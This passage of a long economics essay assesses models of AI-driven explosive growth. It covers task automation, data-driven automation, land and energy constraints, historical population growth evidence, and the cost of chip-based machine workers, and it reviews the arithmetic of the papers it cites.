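Combining these shares with official data on output and income, they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Switching from people to machines adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when both cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machine improves faster than a person would have. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

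This is a convincing account of why better machines alone haven't accelerated growth, but the figures depend heavily on the AI system's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and history gives the theory little support. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The figures also depend on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend it by pointing out that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines.

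### How slowly growth accelerates in their model

They then simulate an economy where ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In the January 2026 draft, income per person is 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March draft lowers the elasticity between tasks from 0.5 to 0.3, and the gain in 2060 falls to 13%. Jones's slides from May show slightly larger gains than the March draft, marking 4%, 15% and 38% along the path instead of 3%, 13% and 35%.

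Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a single number:

Φ = (λ/φ) · (θ_people + s/(1 − s) · θ_machines)

θ_people and θ_machines are the percentage increases in the productivity of people and machines at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and s is capital's long-run share of income. Jones and Tonetti set λ/φ to one third, θ_people to 0.5 and θ_machines to 4.13. With s at about 0.36, these values give a Φ of 0.95. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and the population grows, but it explodes if Φ is above 1, even with a constant population.

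At 0.95, with population growth of 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year. Growth approaches that rate so slowly that it is still only 2.5% in 2075.

Φ could easily have come out above 1. It would pass 1 if capital's share settled at 38% instead of 36%, all else equal, and the share was already 42% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut for calculating Φ from the data. It yields about 1 with an elasticity of 0.3 and 1.3 with the January draft's 0.5, and the economy in that draft had returns strong enough for an explosion. Yet this difference hardly affects the next few decades, so their model is much better evidence that growth would accelerate slowly than that it would stop short of an explosion.

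All of this assumes that the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. The three paths look almost the same for 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which one the economy was on.

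In a second calibration, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, which makes Φ 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on a later version of the paper, reports growth of 13% by 2040 in this case.

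### Is AI just more automation?

The simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation, or at most as the computer industry's history applied to everything. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the same model could have been written ten years ago. In the model, a single idea improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that hold production back. The model also doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so AI can't specifically speed up its own improvement.

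The point about directed research is the stronger objection, because a better machine would earn the most at a weak link. But it may not change the result much. Firms had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti study, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. The objection holds only if AI makes it possible to solve problems that firms previously tried and failed to solve.

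Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems can apply what they learn on one task to others, unlike past machines, which each did one job. The industry data behind the calibration end between 2017 and 2023. The post predicts general-purpose robots as capable as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It also argues that the elasticity between tasks no longer matters once the remaining weak links aren't human labour.

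That argument is correct within Jones and Tonetti's own model, where full automation removes the limit whatever the elasticity. So the disagreement is mostly about timing. Jones and Tonetti expect people to be needed for several decades in tasks such as calming an elderly patient with dementia or rewiring an old building. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a well-known competition in 2005. That single example doesn't show that general-purpose robots would be equally slow, though physical work may not progress as rapidly as computer-based tasks have.

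### When automation feeds on data

In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data about a task lets machines take it over, and firms produce that data as a by-product of doing the task. For example, a law firm's old cases can help train a system that drafts new ones. More data makes a machine more productive, but with diminishing returns.

If tasks are complements, this process automates every task in the long run. A neglected task becomes a bottleneck that holds back output, so firms do more of it, which generates the data that machines need to automate it. If tasks are very good substitutes, firms can concentrate their machines on the tasks with the most data, and automation of the rest may stall.

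With a fixed amount of capital, automating the last tasks takes a very long time. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For example, if the share fell in inverse proportion to the square root of time and reached 10% after 25 years, it would reach 5% in year 100 and 2.5% in year 400. Data that are useful for several tasks can speed this up. But when data from software tasks are mainly useful for other software tasks, machines become so valuable in software that firms have less reason to use them elsewhere, which can delay automation in the wider economy.

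If firms can invest in more machines, output instead becomes infinite at a finite date, because more capital produces more output and therefore more data, which make capital more productive. Farboodi and colleagues prove this even when tasks are strong complements and data have steeply diminishing returns. As that date approaches, machines do almost everything, so d is close to 1, and data replace research as the added source of growth.

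The proof requires that machines can become arbitrarily productive at every task, given enough data. This excludes the case where 3% of tasks always need a person. The proof also treats all tasks alike and gives no date for an explosion. It does show that complementary tasks don't by themselves prevent one, and Jones and Tonetti reach the same conclusion in a different way. Another model, *GATE* (2025), links growth to advances in computing power, algorithms and automation. The research group Epoch AI hosts it online so that users can try their own assumptions.

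### Signs in the national accounts

William Nordhaus studied a simpler path to a singularity, which Farboodi and colleagues describe as one where capital and labour are gross substitutes and the productivity of capital grows exponentially. On this path, capital's share of income should rise as machines become cheaper, and the share going to the fastest-improving machines should rise most. Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data and concluded in 2021 that a singularity was not near.

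More recent figures are mixed. Capital's share in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's data. Machines replacing people would cause such a rise, but higher markups could also explain much of it. The share of income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now have vastly more computing power. The price of computing has fallen faster than its use has grown, as happens when the elasticity is below 1.

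The computer share is the better test, because a rise in markups wouldn't produce the pattern that the theory requires. But it mostly covers a period when computers were tools that people used in their jobs. If computers began to do whole jobs, firms might spend more on them as their price fell, and the share would start to rise.

A third indicator is the measured productivity of capital, which has fallen by about 1% a year in American private business since 1950. This decline can be a sign of automation, so it is not necessarily strong evidence against growth driven by machines. When firms automate more tasks, they spread their machines over more of them, which lowers the measured productivity of capital even if every machine is improving.

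### How much labour does AI itself need?

AI companies can grow very quickly while the rest of the economy stays much the same. Their growth would become independent of people only if they and all their suppliers, including those that design chips, build data centres and generate electricity, needed very little labour.

Suppose an AI company spends a quarter of its revenue on staff and the rest on computing. The data centres that supply the computing pay 10% of their revenue to workers and 60% to chipmakers, who pay 30% of theirs to workers. In total, 46% of the AI company's revenue goes to labour, almost twice the share it pays its own staff.

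The 76% threshold means that an economy made up only of this supply chain, with r at 0.32 and Cobb-Douglas production, could sustain its own growth if labour received less than about 24% of income in both production and research. If machines did all the research, labour's share of production income would have to be below 32%. Estimates for chips and software suggest a higher r, which would allow labour a larger share.

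Labour's share of income in the relevant American industries was well above these limits before AI systems could write much software. In Jones and Tonetti's data for 2017, computers and electronics and the industry that includes software publishing each paid about 46% of income to capital, leaving 54% for labour. Machines nevertheless did more than 85% of the tasks in computers and electronics. Labour's share in agriculture was closer to the limits, at about 34% in 2021, although much of the capital counted there is land.

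These shares count only each industry's own workers, so they leave out workers at suppliers, including the foreign factories that make many of the chips American firms design. They also describe an industry that sold mainly to people and had large sales and support staffs, which a supply chain of machines might not need. Calculating a current figure for the whole chain would require tracing payments through every supplier. That figure would measure how far AI can grow without people more directly than the growth of AI companies' revenue does.

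## Land, energy and other inputs that cannot be multiplied

An economy in which machines did all the work would still need land to build on, energy to run the machines and minerals to make them from. Output can't buy unlimited amounts of these. If the inputs that investment can't increase have a combined output elasticity of w, and doubling every physical input doubles output, then the elasticity of everything else is

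d = 1 − w

Growth models usually call any fixed input "land". Land then has the role that labour has in Solow's model. As machines multiply, each has less land to work with and adds slightly less output than the one before.

### A small fixed share

Suppose w is 5% in the machine economy that saves a fifth of its output, loses 5% of its machines a year and starts with half a unit of output per machine. Without new ideas, growth eventually stops, but only after output has risen about 520,000-fold.

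If technology improves at a steady rate, g_A, growth can continue. Its long-run rate is g_A / (1 − d), as when research has a maximum speed, because machines eventually grow as fast as output. With d = 1 − w, this becomes Trammell and Korinek's formula:

g = g_A / w

If technology improves by 1% a year, output eventually grows by 20% a year. The same progress would produce growth of only 1.5% if workers were the fixed input, with an elasticity of two thirds. Because production needs land, growth does not accelerate without limit, but Trammell and Korinek call this "a technicality" when the land share is small.

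They don't calculate how long growth takes to reach 20%, but it follows from the same equations. Close to the long-run rate, the remaining gap shrinks each year by a fraction w × (δ + g), where δ is the rate of wear and g is the long-run growth rate. That fraction is 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%, so closing half the gap takes about 55 years. An economy that starts far below the long-run rate needs even longer.

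| Land share | Growth of technology | Growth of output at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 4.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% | Stops |
| 5% | 1% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 12.9% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 10% |

In the middle row, growth takes a century to get halfway from its starting rate to 20%, and by then output is about 12,000 times its original level. The long-run rate is therefore a poor forecast of growth in any particular decade.

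If machines also do the research, the condition d + r > 1 becomes

r > w

A 1% larger economy gains r% from additional ideas and loses w% because its land hasn't grown. If r is 0.32 and w is 0.05, growth accelerates, but somewhat more slowly than if production needed no land. The growth rate doubles after output has risen 26-fold instead of 17-fold (with λ at 1). Growth could accelerate even if machines did only part of the research. If production were fully automated and research followed a Cobb-Douglas function, an exponent of about 16% for machines in research would be enough.

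### What land and resources earn

The usual estimate of w is the share of income that goes to owners of natural resources. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, put it below 5% of world income, and at about 3% in 2019. Their measure covers oil, gas, coal and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture. The share has risen and fallen with fuel prices but shows no trend since 1970, although the world's population has doubled.

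Eden and Kuruc ask whether a larger population makes people richer or poorer. More people produce more ideas but have less land each, so the same inequality applies, and income per person rises if r exceeds the resource share. They compare a resource share of 0.03 with an r of about 0.3 and conclude that the ideas matter more. The same comparison applies to adding machine workers instead of people, provided that the machines also do research.

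Their figure leaves out urban land, which may be the land that factories and data centres would compete for most. Rognlie estimates that housing earned about 9% of income in the G7 economies in 2010. Counting all of this as payment for land, and none for buildings, gives a rough upper limit for land under homes and would raise w from 5% to 14%. Land under shops, offices and factories would add more. The total would probably still be well below 0.32, but it could exceed the lowest estimate of r, 0.12, which assumes that additional researchers mostly duplicate each other's work.

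Eden and Kuruc also test two less favourable assumptions. In one, new technology makes people and machines more productive but doesn't save resources. In the terms used here, this multiplies r by 1 − w, lowering it only from 0.32 to 0.30. In the other, a larger economy destroys some of the resources it depends on, for instance by building over farmland. If every 1% of expansion destroyed 1% of all resources, the loss from scarcity would double, so r would have to exceed 10% instead of 5%. That condition is still easy to meet, although this smooth formula would not describe ecosystems that collapse suddenly.

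### If machines can't replace resources

All these calculations hold w constant while machines multiply. This is correct if production is Cobb-Douglas in machines and resources, but if the two are gross complements, resources take a growing share of income as they become scarce relative to machines.

The table shows how far the economy can expand before the resource share rises from 5% to 32%, at which point the usual American estimate of r no longer exceeds the share. It keeps the quantity of resources fixed, and it holds technology constant to isolate the effect of additional machines.

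| Elasticity of substitution between machines and resources | Machines when the share reaches 32% | Output by then | Most that machines alone could ever add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 times the start | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 6.4 times | 20 times |
| 0.7 | 170 times | 76 times | 1,100 times |
| 0.8 | 6,400 times | 1,700 times | 160,000 times |

An elasticity of 0.8 would hardly matter for a long time, whereas one of 0.25 would be a severe constraint within a single doubling.

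For energy, the elasticity depends on how long firms have to adjust. Trammell and Korinek report that economists often estimate it to be far below 1 over short periods and significantly higher over long ones. A factory whose electricity becomes expensive can do little about it this month, but over twenty years it can replace its motors, insulate its buildings or change its products. The long-run figure is the relevant one for sustained growth, though an economy that doubled every two or three years might never have time for the slower adjustments.

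Eden and Kuruc infer a long-run elasticity of substitution of about 1 from the flat share of income going to natural resources. Since 1970, machines and labour have both grown faster than the use of fossil fuels, farmland, fresh water, timber and wild fish. If these resources had been complements to machines and labour, and technology had not changed, their share of income should have risen.

Technology did improve, however, and better engines and higher crop yields let each unit of fuel or land do more. This affects income shares in the same way as having more fuel or land. Eden and Kuruc acknowledge research by John Hassler and colleagues showing that resources can be strong complements in the short run and still earn a constant share if enough innovation goes into saving them. Half a century of flat shares is consistent with either explanation.

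The limited range of the data is also a problem. Eden and Kuruc calculate that if resources became half as plentiful relative to people and machines, their share would reach 30% only if the elasticity were as low as about 0.21. That is reassuring for the populations they study, which are near today's size, but they say they have little confidence in statements about much larger ones. If machines multiplied a thousandfold while resources stayed fixed, an elasticity of 0.72 would be enough to raise the share to 30% under the same formula.

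If resources are complements, growth accelerates at first and begins to slow only once their share of income rises above r. In the limit that Trammell and Korinek consider, resources receive almost all income and additional machines add almost nothing to output. At that point d is close to zero, so output can grow only as fast as technology makes the same resources more productive. For growth to sustain itself, research must raise output enough to support its own expansion, which requires an r of at least 1. Most estimates of r for the whole economy are below 1, so growth would eventually fade even if every job were automated. The early acceleration could still be large, because the resource share starts far below r.

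### How much energy and land there is

A resource holds back growth in this way only once the economy can't get more of it. Fossil fuels will run out or become too costly to extract, but other energy sources can replace them. Eden and Kuruc point out that people can draw on fish and timber only as fast as they regrow, while a mineral such as lithium stays available if recycling wastes little. The rare-earth metals used in electronics are spread thinly through much of the Earth's crust, so Trammell and Korinek think they shouldn't limit growth permanently as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them. That leaves energy and land as the main inputs that could hold back growth.

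Published estimates of how far energy use could grow differ by a factor of about five. Erdil and Besiroglu divide 44,000 terawatts of sunlight by 40 terawatts of energy use, which leaves room for about a thousandfold expansion. Trammell and Korinek, relying partly on a 2013 source, put sunlight at the Earth's surface at more than 5,000 times energy use. The world currently uses about 20 terawatts. Sunlight at the surface averages about 185 watts per square metre across day, night and all seasons, or roughly 94,000 terawatts for the whole planet. The ratio is therefore about 4,700, close to Trammell and Korinek's estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for energy use seems to be about twice the actual value, and their figure for sunlight about half.

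But no economy could use all of that. Most of the light falls on the sea, and solar panels turn only about a fifth of the light they receive into electricity. Panels covering all land would supply about 275 times present energy use, and panels on a tenth of the land about 28 times. Electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in coal or oil, so the effective figures are somewhat higher. Nuclear power could add to this.

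Erdil and Besiroglu find that towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They describe this as room to expand by about two orders of magnitude, although the ratio is about 67 and farms already take up nearly half of the habitable area. Buildings can also be made taller, so built-up land is a less rigid limit than sunlight.

If energy use rose in strict proportion to output, the economy in the middle row of the first table, with a land share of 5% and technology improving by 1% a year, would need 28 times its original energy after about 45 years, when output would be growing by 9% a year. After about 93 years it would need 4,700 times the original amount, with growth still near 12%. It would run short of sunlight long before reaching its theoretical growth rate of 20%. Using less energy per unit of output or collecting energy in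 space would postpone the shortage, though Erdil and Besiroglu note that even then the speed of light limits how quickly an economy can expand.

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that these limits allow a hundredfold expansion, and conclude that explosive growth could still happen if full automation arrived within 20 years. A hundredfold expansion spread evenly over 20 years falls a little short of their threshold of 30% growth a year, which would require the expansion to take about 17 and a half years. Their main point still holds, because physical limits leave room for a great deal of growth, and rapid growth would use up that room within decades.

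### When people were the input that output could buy

History is one test of whether growth can accelerate when an input is fixed. Until about 1900 labour was accumulable, as Davidson emphasises, while land stayed more or less fixed.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that population grows until income per person falls back to a constant level. With a land share of w, output per person is proportional to A · P^(−w), where A is the level of technology and P is population. Keeping output per person constant therefore requires P to be proportional to A^(1/w). If w is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

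These people also have ideas. If everyone is a potential inventor, the research equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(−φ) · P^λ. Since A is proportional to P^w, this becomes

growth rate of technology ∝ P^(λ − wφ)

Population grows 1/w times as fast as technology, so population growth speeds up as population rises if λ > wφ, or equivalently r > w. The same threshold applies to a farming economy whose population depends on the harvest and to an economy of machines that build machines.

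The land share was higher in the past. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of it, because landlords who took part of the crop as rent usually took less than half, and people in even very poor economies did other work besides farming. A footnote also gives an example with a land share of 10% and separate shares for capital and labour.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population since one million BCE. The estimates put population growth at less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.04% a year from then until the year 1, 0.07% a year until 1600, and 2% a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and population size explained 92% of the variation in growth. The pattern also appears in separate data for Europe, China and India since 200 BCE. It broke down in the late twentieth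 century, which Kremer attributes to smaller families rather than scarce land.

The isolated regions that Davidson cites give a more demanding test. Kremer chose a rate of invention that matched the population density of Europe, Asia and Africa in 1500, then used it to predict density in the other regions. The predictions for Australia and Tasmania were about right, at roughly 0.03 people per square kilometre. For the Americas, which had the second-largest population, the prediction was 0.06, against an actual 0.36. The model ranks the regions correctly but underestimates density in the Americas by a factor of six.

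Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a similar curve to the value of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with random shocks that affect later growth. Projected forward, the curve reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't treat this as a forecast, and the curve clearly fits some periods badly. When Roodman predicted each figure using only earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths, and growth since 1990 was slower than the curve implied. The high output around the Industrial Revolution looks more like a break in the pattern than random variation.

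Roodman's technical companion paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), also lets the economy affect its own supply of natural resources. The infinities then disappear, but explosive growth can turn into collapse. Kremer leaves out this possibility by holding land fixed.

### How good is the evidence?

Ben Garfinkel examined the historical evidence in detail in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and doubts that a single smooth process produced it. Garfinkel argues that Kremer's regressions show little more than that population growth is faster now than it was long ago, which nobody disputed. Growth may instead have risen in a few jumps. The economist Robin Hanson proposes three long periods of constant growth, each much faster than the last. In another account, growth slowed within each era until a breakthrough such as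 farming raised it again. If growth did not accelerate smoothly, Garfinkel prefers a messier account, with a rough upper limit on growth in each era.

The data can't easily settle this. Researchers often estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the inhabited area by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. These estimates therefore rise as people settle new continents, whether or not their technology improved. Roodman's early output figures aren't an independent check, because the first is an estimate of four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

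Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that Kremer had tested more than Garfinkel acknowledged, including whether the errors behaved like random noise. Roodman also objected that Garfinkel mostly argued against one curve, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. Growth accelerates without limit whenever the growth rate rises with size at all, and Roodman estimates that it rose with output to the power of about 0.55. But Roodman accepts that growth may have come in episodes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* later described the fit with accelerating growth as reasonable but ambiguous, which seems fair.

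Growth has not accelerated in recent decades. One of Roodman's colleagues points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that this counts against Roodman's curve but not against semi-endogenous models, because higher output no longer leads to a larger population.

### What the past implies about r

If growth did accelerate smoothly, r was greater than the land share at the time. With a land share of one third, r would have had to be above 0.33, slightly more than the modern American estimate of 0.32. With a land share of 10%, the modern estimate would have been more than enough.

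The speed of the acceleration also provides evidence about r, because it depends on λ − wφ. Kremer's estimates of this exponent range from 0.91 to 1.43, and Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is roughly comparable for the period when output and population grew together. If λ is set to 1, each estimate implies a value of r.

| Land share at the time | r if the exponent is 0.55 | r if the exponent is 0.91 |
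|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| 33% | 0.74 | 3.6 |

The results range from below the modern estimate to more than ten times as high. Kremer's other three estimates are above 1. In this model, that requires λ to be above 1 too, meaning that doubling the number of people more than doubles the flow of ideas. Kremer suggests this could have happened as cities brought more people into contact and let them specialise.

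Kremer also combines the historical exponent with modern growth, assuming that productivity grows by 2% a year and population by 1%. This gives an r of 2, but it uses population as the measure of research. Modern estimates of r are much lower because American research has grown by more than 4% a year, several times as fast as the population.

Pre-industrial history is therefore some evidence that r is above w, but it barely helps in choosing between an r of 0.2 and an r of 2. The evidence is weaker if growth came in jumps, since each jump could have had its own cause. Invention before 1800 was also mostly a by-product of farming and crafts, and ideas may be harder to find today.

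Erdil and Besiroglu use the same history to estimate how often new limits appear. Growth rates have risen by about one and a half orders of magnitude since farming began, and in that time there was one major bottleneck, when population growth stopped keeping pace with output. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth rose tenfold again. Their final estimate is substantially lower, partly because measured returns to scale look well above the threshold and partly because a surge of new machine workers could raise growth for a time anyway. A rate based on one event is very uncertain in both directions, and it cannot show whether the next limit would be land, energy or something that nobody has yet thought to measure.

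## How fast an economy of machines would grow

An economy can be past the threshold for self-sustaining growth and still grow slowly. With constant returns and fixed technology, its growth rate is the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. The machine economy that grew by 5% a year produced half a unit of output per unit of capital. In the United States in 2019, $70 trillion of capital helped to produce $20 trillion of output, or 29 cents of output per dollar of capital. If machines could replace workers, output per dollar of capital would depend mainly on the price of a machine that does one worker's job.

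### The growth formula

Erdil and Besiroglu use a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.7 for workers and 0.3 for other capital. Fitting it to the 2019 figures, with 180 million workers, gives a productivity term of 2,337. Machine workers then become available at c dollars each. Long-run growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to machine workers and 30% to everything else, which multiplies the productivity term by 0.54. Ignoring depreciation,

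growth ≈ 1,262 · s · c^(−0.7)

where s is the saving rate. At a c of $15,000, a dollar of capital produces about $1.50 a year, so an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by 30% a year. At $150,000 it would have to save all its output to grow that fast.

Growth would be even faster at first. In this model an extra worker adds about $78,000 a year to American output, so a $15,000 machine worker would repay its cost in ten weeks. A fifth of output would buy about 270 million machine workers in the first year, more than America's human workforce, and output would roughly double. Growth would then slow towards 30% a year as more workers shared the existing buildings and equipment.

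The calculation is weak because it assumes that a Cobb-Douglas function holds across a 60-fold fall in other capital per worker. By the time growth settles at 30%, each machine worker has only $6,400 of such capital, compared with about $390,000 per American worker in 2019. Some of that $390,000 is housing, which machines don't need. If the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment is 0.5, well within the range of usual estimates, long-run growth with the same $15,000 machine worker is 11% instead of 30%, before any depreciation.

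### What a machine worker costs

The $15,000 comes from 2023 prices for Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the chip costs $30,000, performs 4,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, runs at 40% of that speed for three years and uses $30,000 of energy. They combine this with Joseph Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain.

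Two mistakes make the $15,000 figure too low. Erdil and Besiroglu divide the chip's cost by all the work it does in three years, which gives roughly the cost of one year's work, but the formula should use the purchase price. Their speed of 4,000 trillion operations a second also assumes a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros, and its ordinary speed is about half that. A machine worker therefore needed one and a quarter H100s, which cost $37,500 in 2023. At that price the formula gives growth of 16% instead of 30%.

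Cheaper computing has since made up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. By the end of 2025, 10^15 operations a second cost about $14,300 in chips, again at 40% of full speed. Prices from 2026 are less certain. IntuitionLabs cites guides that price a rack of 72 GB300s, a more recent Nvidia chip, at $3 million to $6.5 million. At 4-bit precision, which some AI models now use, that comes to between $7,000 and $15,000 per machine worker.

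Chips also need servers, buildings, cooling and power connections. Epoch AI puts the cost of Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle at $35 billion, for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100, or $62,500 per machine worker.

But a machine can work 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, a difference Erdil and Besiroglu leave out. If there is always work to do, each machine does the work of 4.2 people, and the full cost of replacing one person falls to about $15,000. Their original figure is therefore reasonable, though partly by luck.

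Physical work also requires a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for the kind of industrial robot used for spot welding, and expect prices to fall as factories make more robots. At that price, a robot that does 4.2 jobs would add $24,000 per worker replaced.

| What the cost includes | Cost per worker replaced | Growth if people save 20% | Growth after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
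| Erdil and Besiroglu's figure | $15,000 | 30% | 11% |
| Chips at 2023 prices | $37,500 | 16% | none |
| Chips at end-2025 prices | $14,300 | 31% | 12% |
| Whole data centre, 40 hours a week | $62,500 | 11% | none |
| Whole data centre, 168 hours a week | $15,000 | 30% | 11% |
| The same, with a robot body | $39,000 | 15% | none |

"None" means that a fifth of output isn't enough to replace the machines that wear out. People would still be working, so output wouldn't collapse, but machines could not drive growth alone.

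Electricity makes little difference to these costs. On the New Carlisle figures, a machine worker draws about 2 kilowatts, which at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to $1,400 a year, shared among four jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu's allowance of $10,000 a year for one H100 is far too high. Building the power stations could be harder than paying for the electricity. Replacing 180 million workers would take about 84 gigawatts. All AI data centres together had a capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

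### How much computation does a worker need?

All these costs depend on the figure of 10^15 operations a second. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that estimates for the brain go up to 10^16, and that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices if the higher figure is right. Needing ten times the computation cuts growth before depreciation by a factor of five.

The brain may also be the wrong comparison, because AI systems don't work the way brains do. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the amount of text that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced with the amount a person would process in a working day, partly by measuring how much GPT-5 wrote to complete software tasks of known length. By this measure, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 7 million people, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. The brain-based method gives about 100,000.

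OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s to run its models. If each H100 cost $50,000, 7 million workers would cost about $3,400 each, and the formula would give growth of 85% before depreciation. The ends of the range correspond to $80 and $60,000 per worker. This estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and a system able to do a whole job might need much more computation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of AI output a day. That would be $75,000 over 250 working days, in addition to the engineer's pay.

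Counting operations also misses improvements in memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run an AI agent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The cost of a machine worker may therefore have fallen faster than chip prices suggest.

### Depreciation

Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as negligible in their main result, which is hard to defend for chips. The last column of the table assumes that 25% of machine workers and 5% of other capital wear out each year. With 70% of capital in machine workers, average depreciation is 19%, which lowers growth from 30% to 11%. Firms could respond by giving each machine worker more long-lasting equipment, but this would raise growth to 13% at most. Reaching 30% would require saving about a third of output. In a footnote, Erdil and Besiroglu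 consider depreciation of 30% on all capital and find that saving 40% would be enough.

The right depreciation rate for chips is uncertain. *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, but chips can do other work after that. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. A chip also loses resale value when better ones appear, even though it does as much work as before. The growth formula should count only the loss of work, so 25% may be too high. At half that rate, growth would be 20%.

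### Shortages and delays

The formula treats c as fixed however many machine workers people buy, but buying on this scale could raise their cost. A fifth of American output is $4 trillion a year, about 17 times the annual rate of world spending on AI chips at the end of 2025. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for AI output was growing roughly tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it 3.4-fold, which would push prices up. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and memory was also scarce. If a surge in demand doubled the cost of a machine worker, growth before depreciation would fall from 30% to 19%.

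Part of a high chip price is profit, which doesn't use up any resources, so the price overstates the resources needed to make a machine worker. For example, Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch AI values at what Google pays its suppliers, delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip. During a shortage, though, the number of chips that factories can make limits growth, whoever receives the profit.

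Factories also take time to build. To allow for this, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that actual investment moves gradually towards the amount people save, closing a fraction η of the gap each year. If growth without delays would be g, growth with delays is

η/2 × (√(1 + 4g/η) − 1)

When η equals g, this is 0.618 × g, a reduction of about 40%. That is enough to keep growth below Erdil and Besiroglu's own 30% threshold, although they conclude that delays can safely be ignored because uncertainty about other inputs matters more.

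| Average delay (1/η) | Growth if it would otherwise be 30% |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% |
| 2 years | 21% |
| 3.3 years | 19% |
| 5 years | 16% |

They also say that only delays much longer than 18 months matter, but this seems to rest on an inverted number. They take a dollar of capital to produce two thirds of a dollar of output a year, whereas their growth formula implies a dollar and a half. A two-year delay and 19% depreciation together lower growth from 11% to 7%.

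Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that investment can speed up. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, and they consider a further doubling plausible if AI helps to build the factories. But China was adopting methods that richer countries had already developed, and it could buy equipment from them. A world economy expanding everywhere at once would have no outside supplier.

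### Hanson's estimates

An earlier calculation, in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), gave even faster growth. It assumed that computer prices halve every two years and general technology improves by 1% a year. While computers only assist people, output in the model grows by 4.3% a year. Once computers can replace people, output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If people keep a few jobs that machines cannot do, worth 5% of output, output doubles every 27 months.

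Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so the extra machines alone could not have sustained this growth. About nine tenths of the 45% comes from falling computer prices, because they now lower the cost of labour. If the price of a given amount of computing instead halved every two and a half years, roughly the long-run trend for AI chips, the model would give growth of 37%.

Hanson called these assumptions conservative, but the model had no depreciation and made new machines available instantly. The paper also cited Hanson's earlier projection that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

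### Would people save enough?

Erdil and Besiroglu's 20% saving rate is in line with past rates in Western countries, and some East Asian countries have saved 40%. High returns could raise or lower saving, because they give people more reason to save but also make them richer, so some may spend more now.

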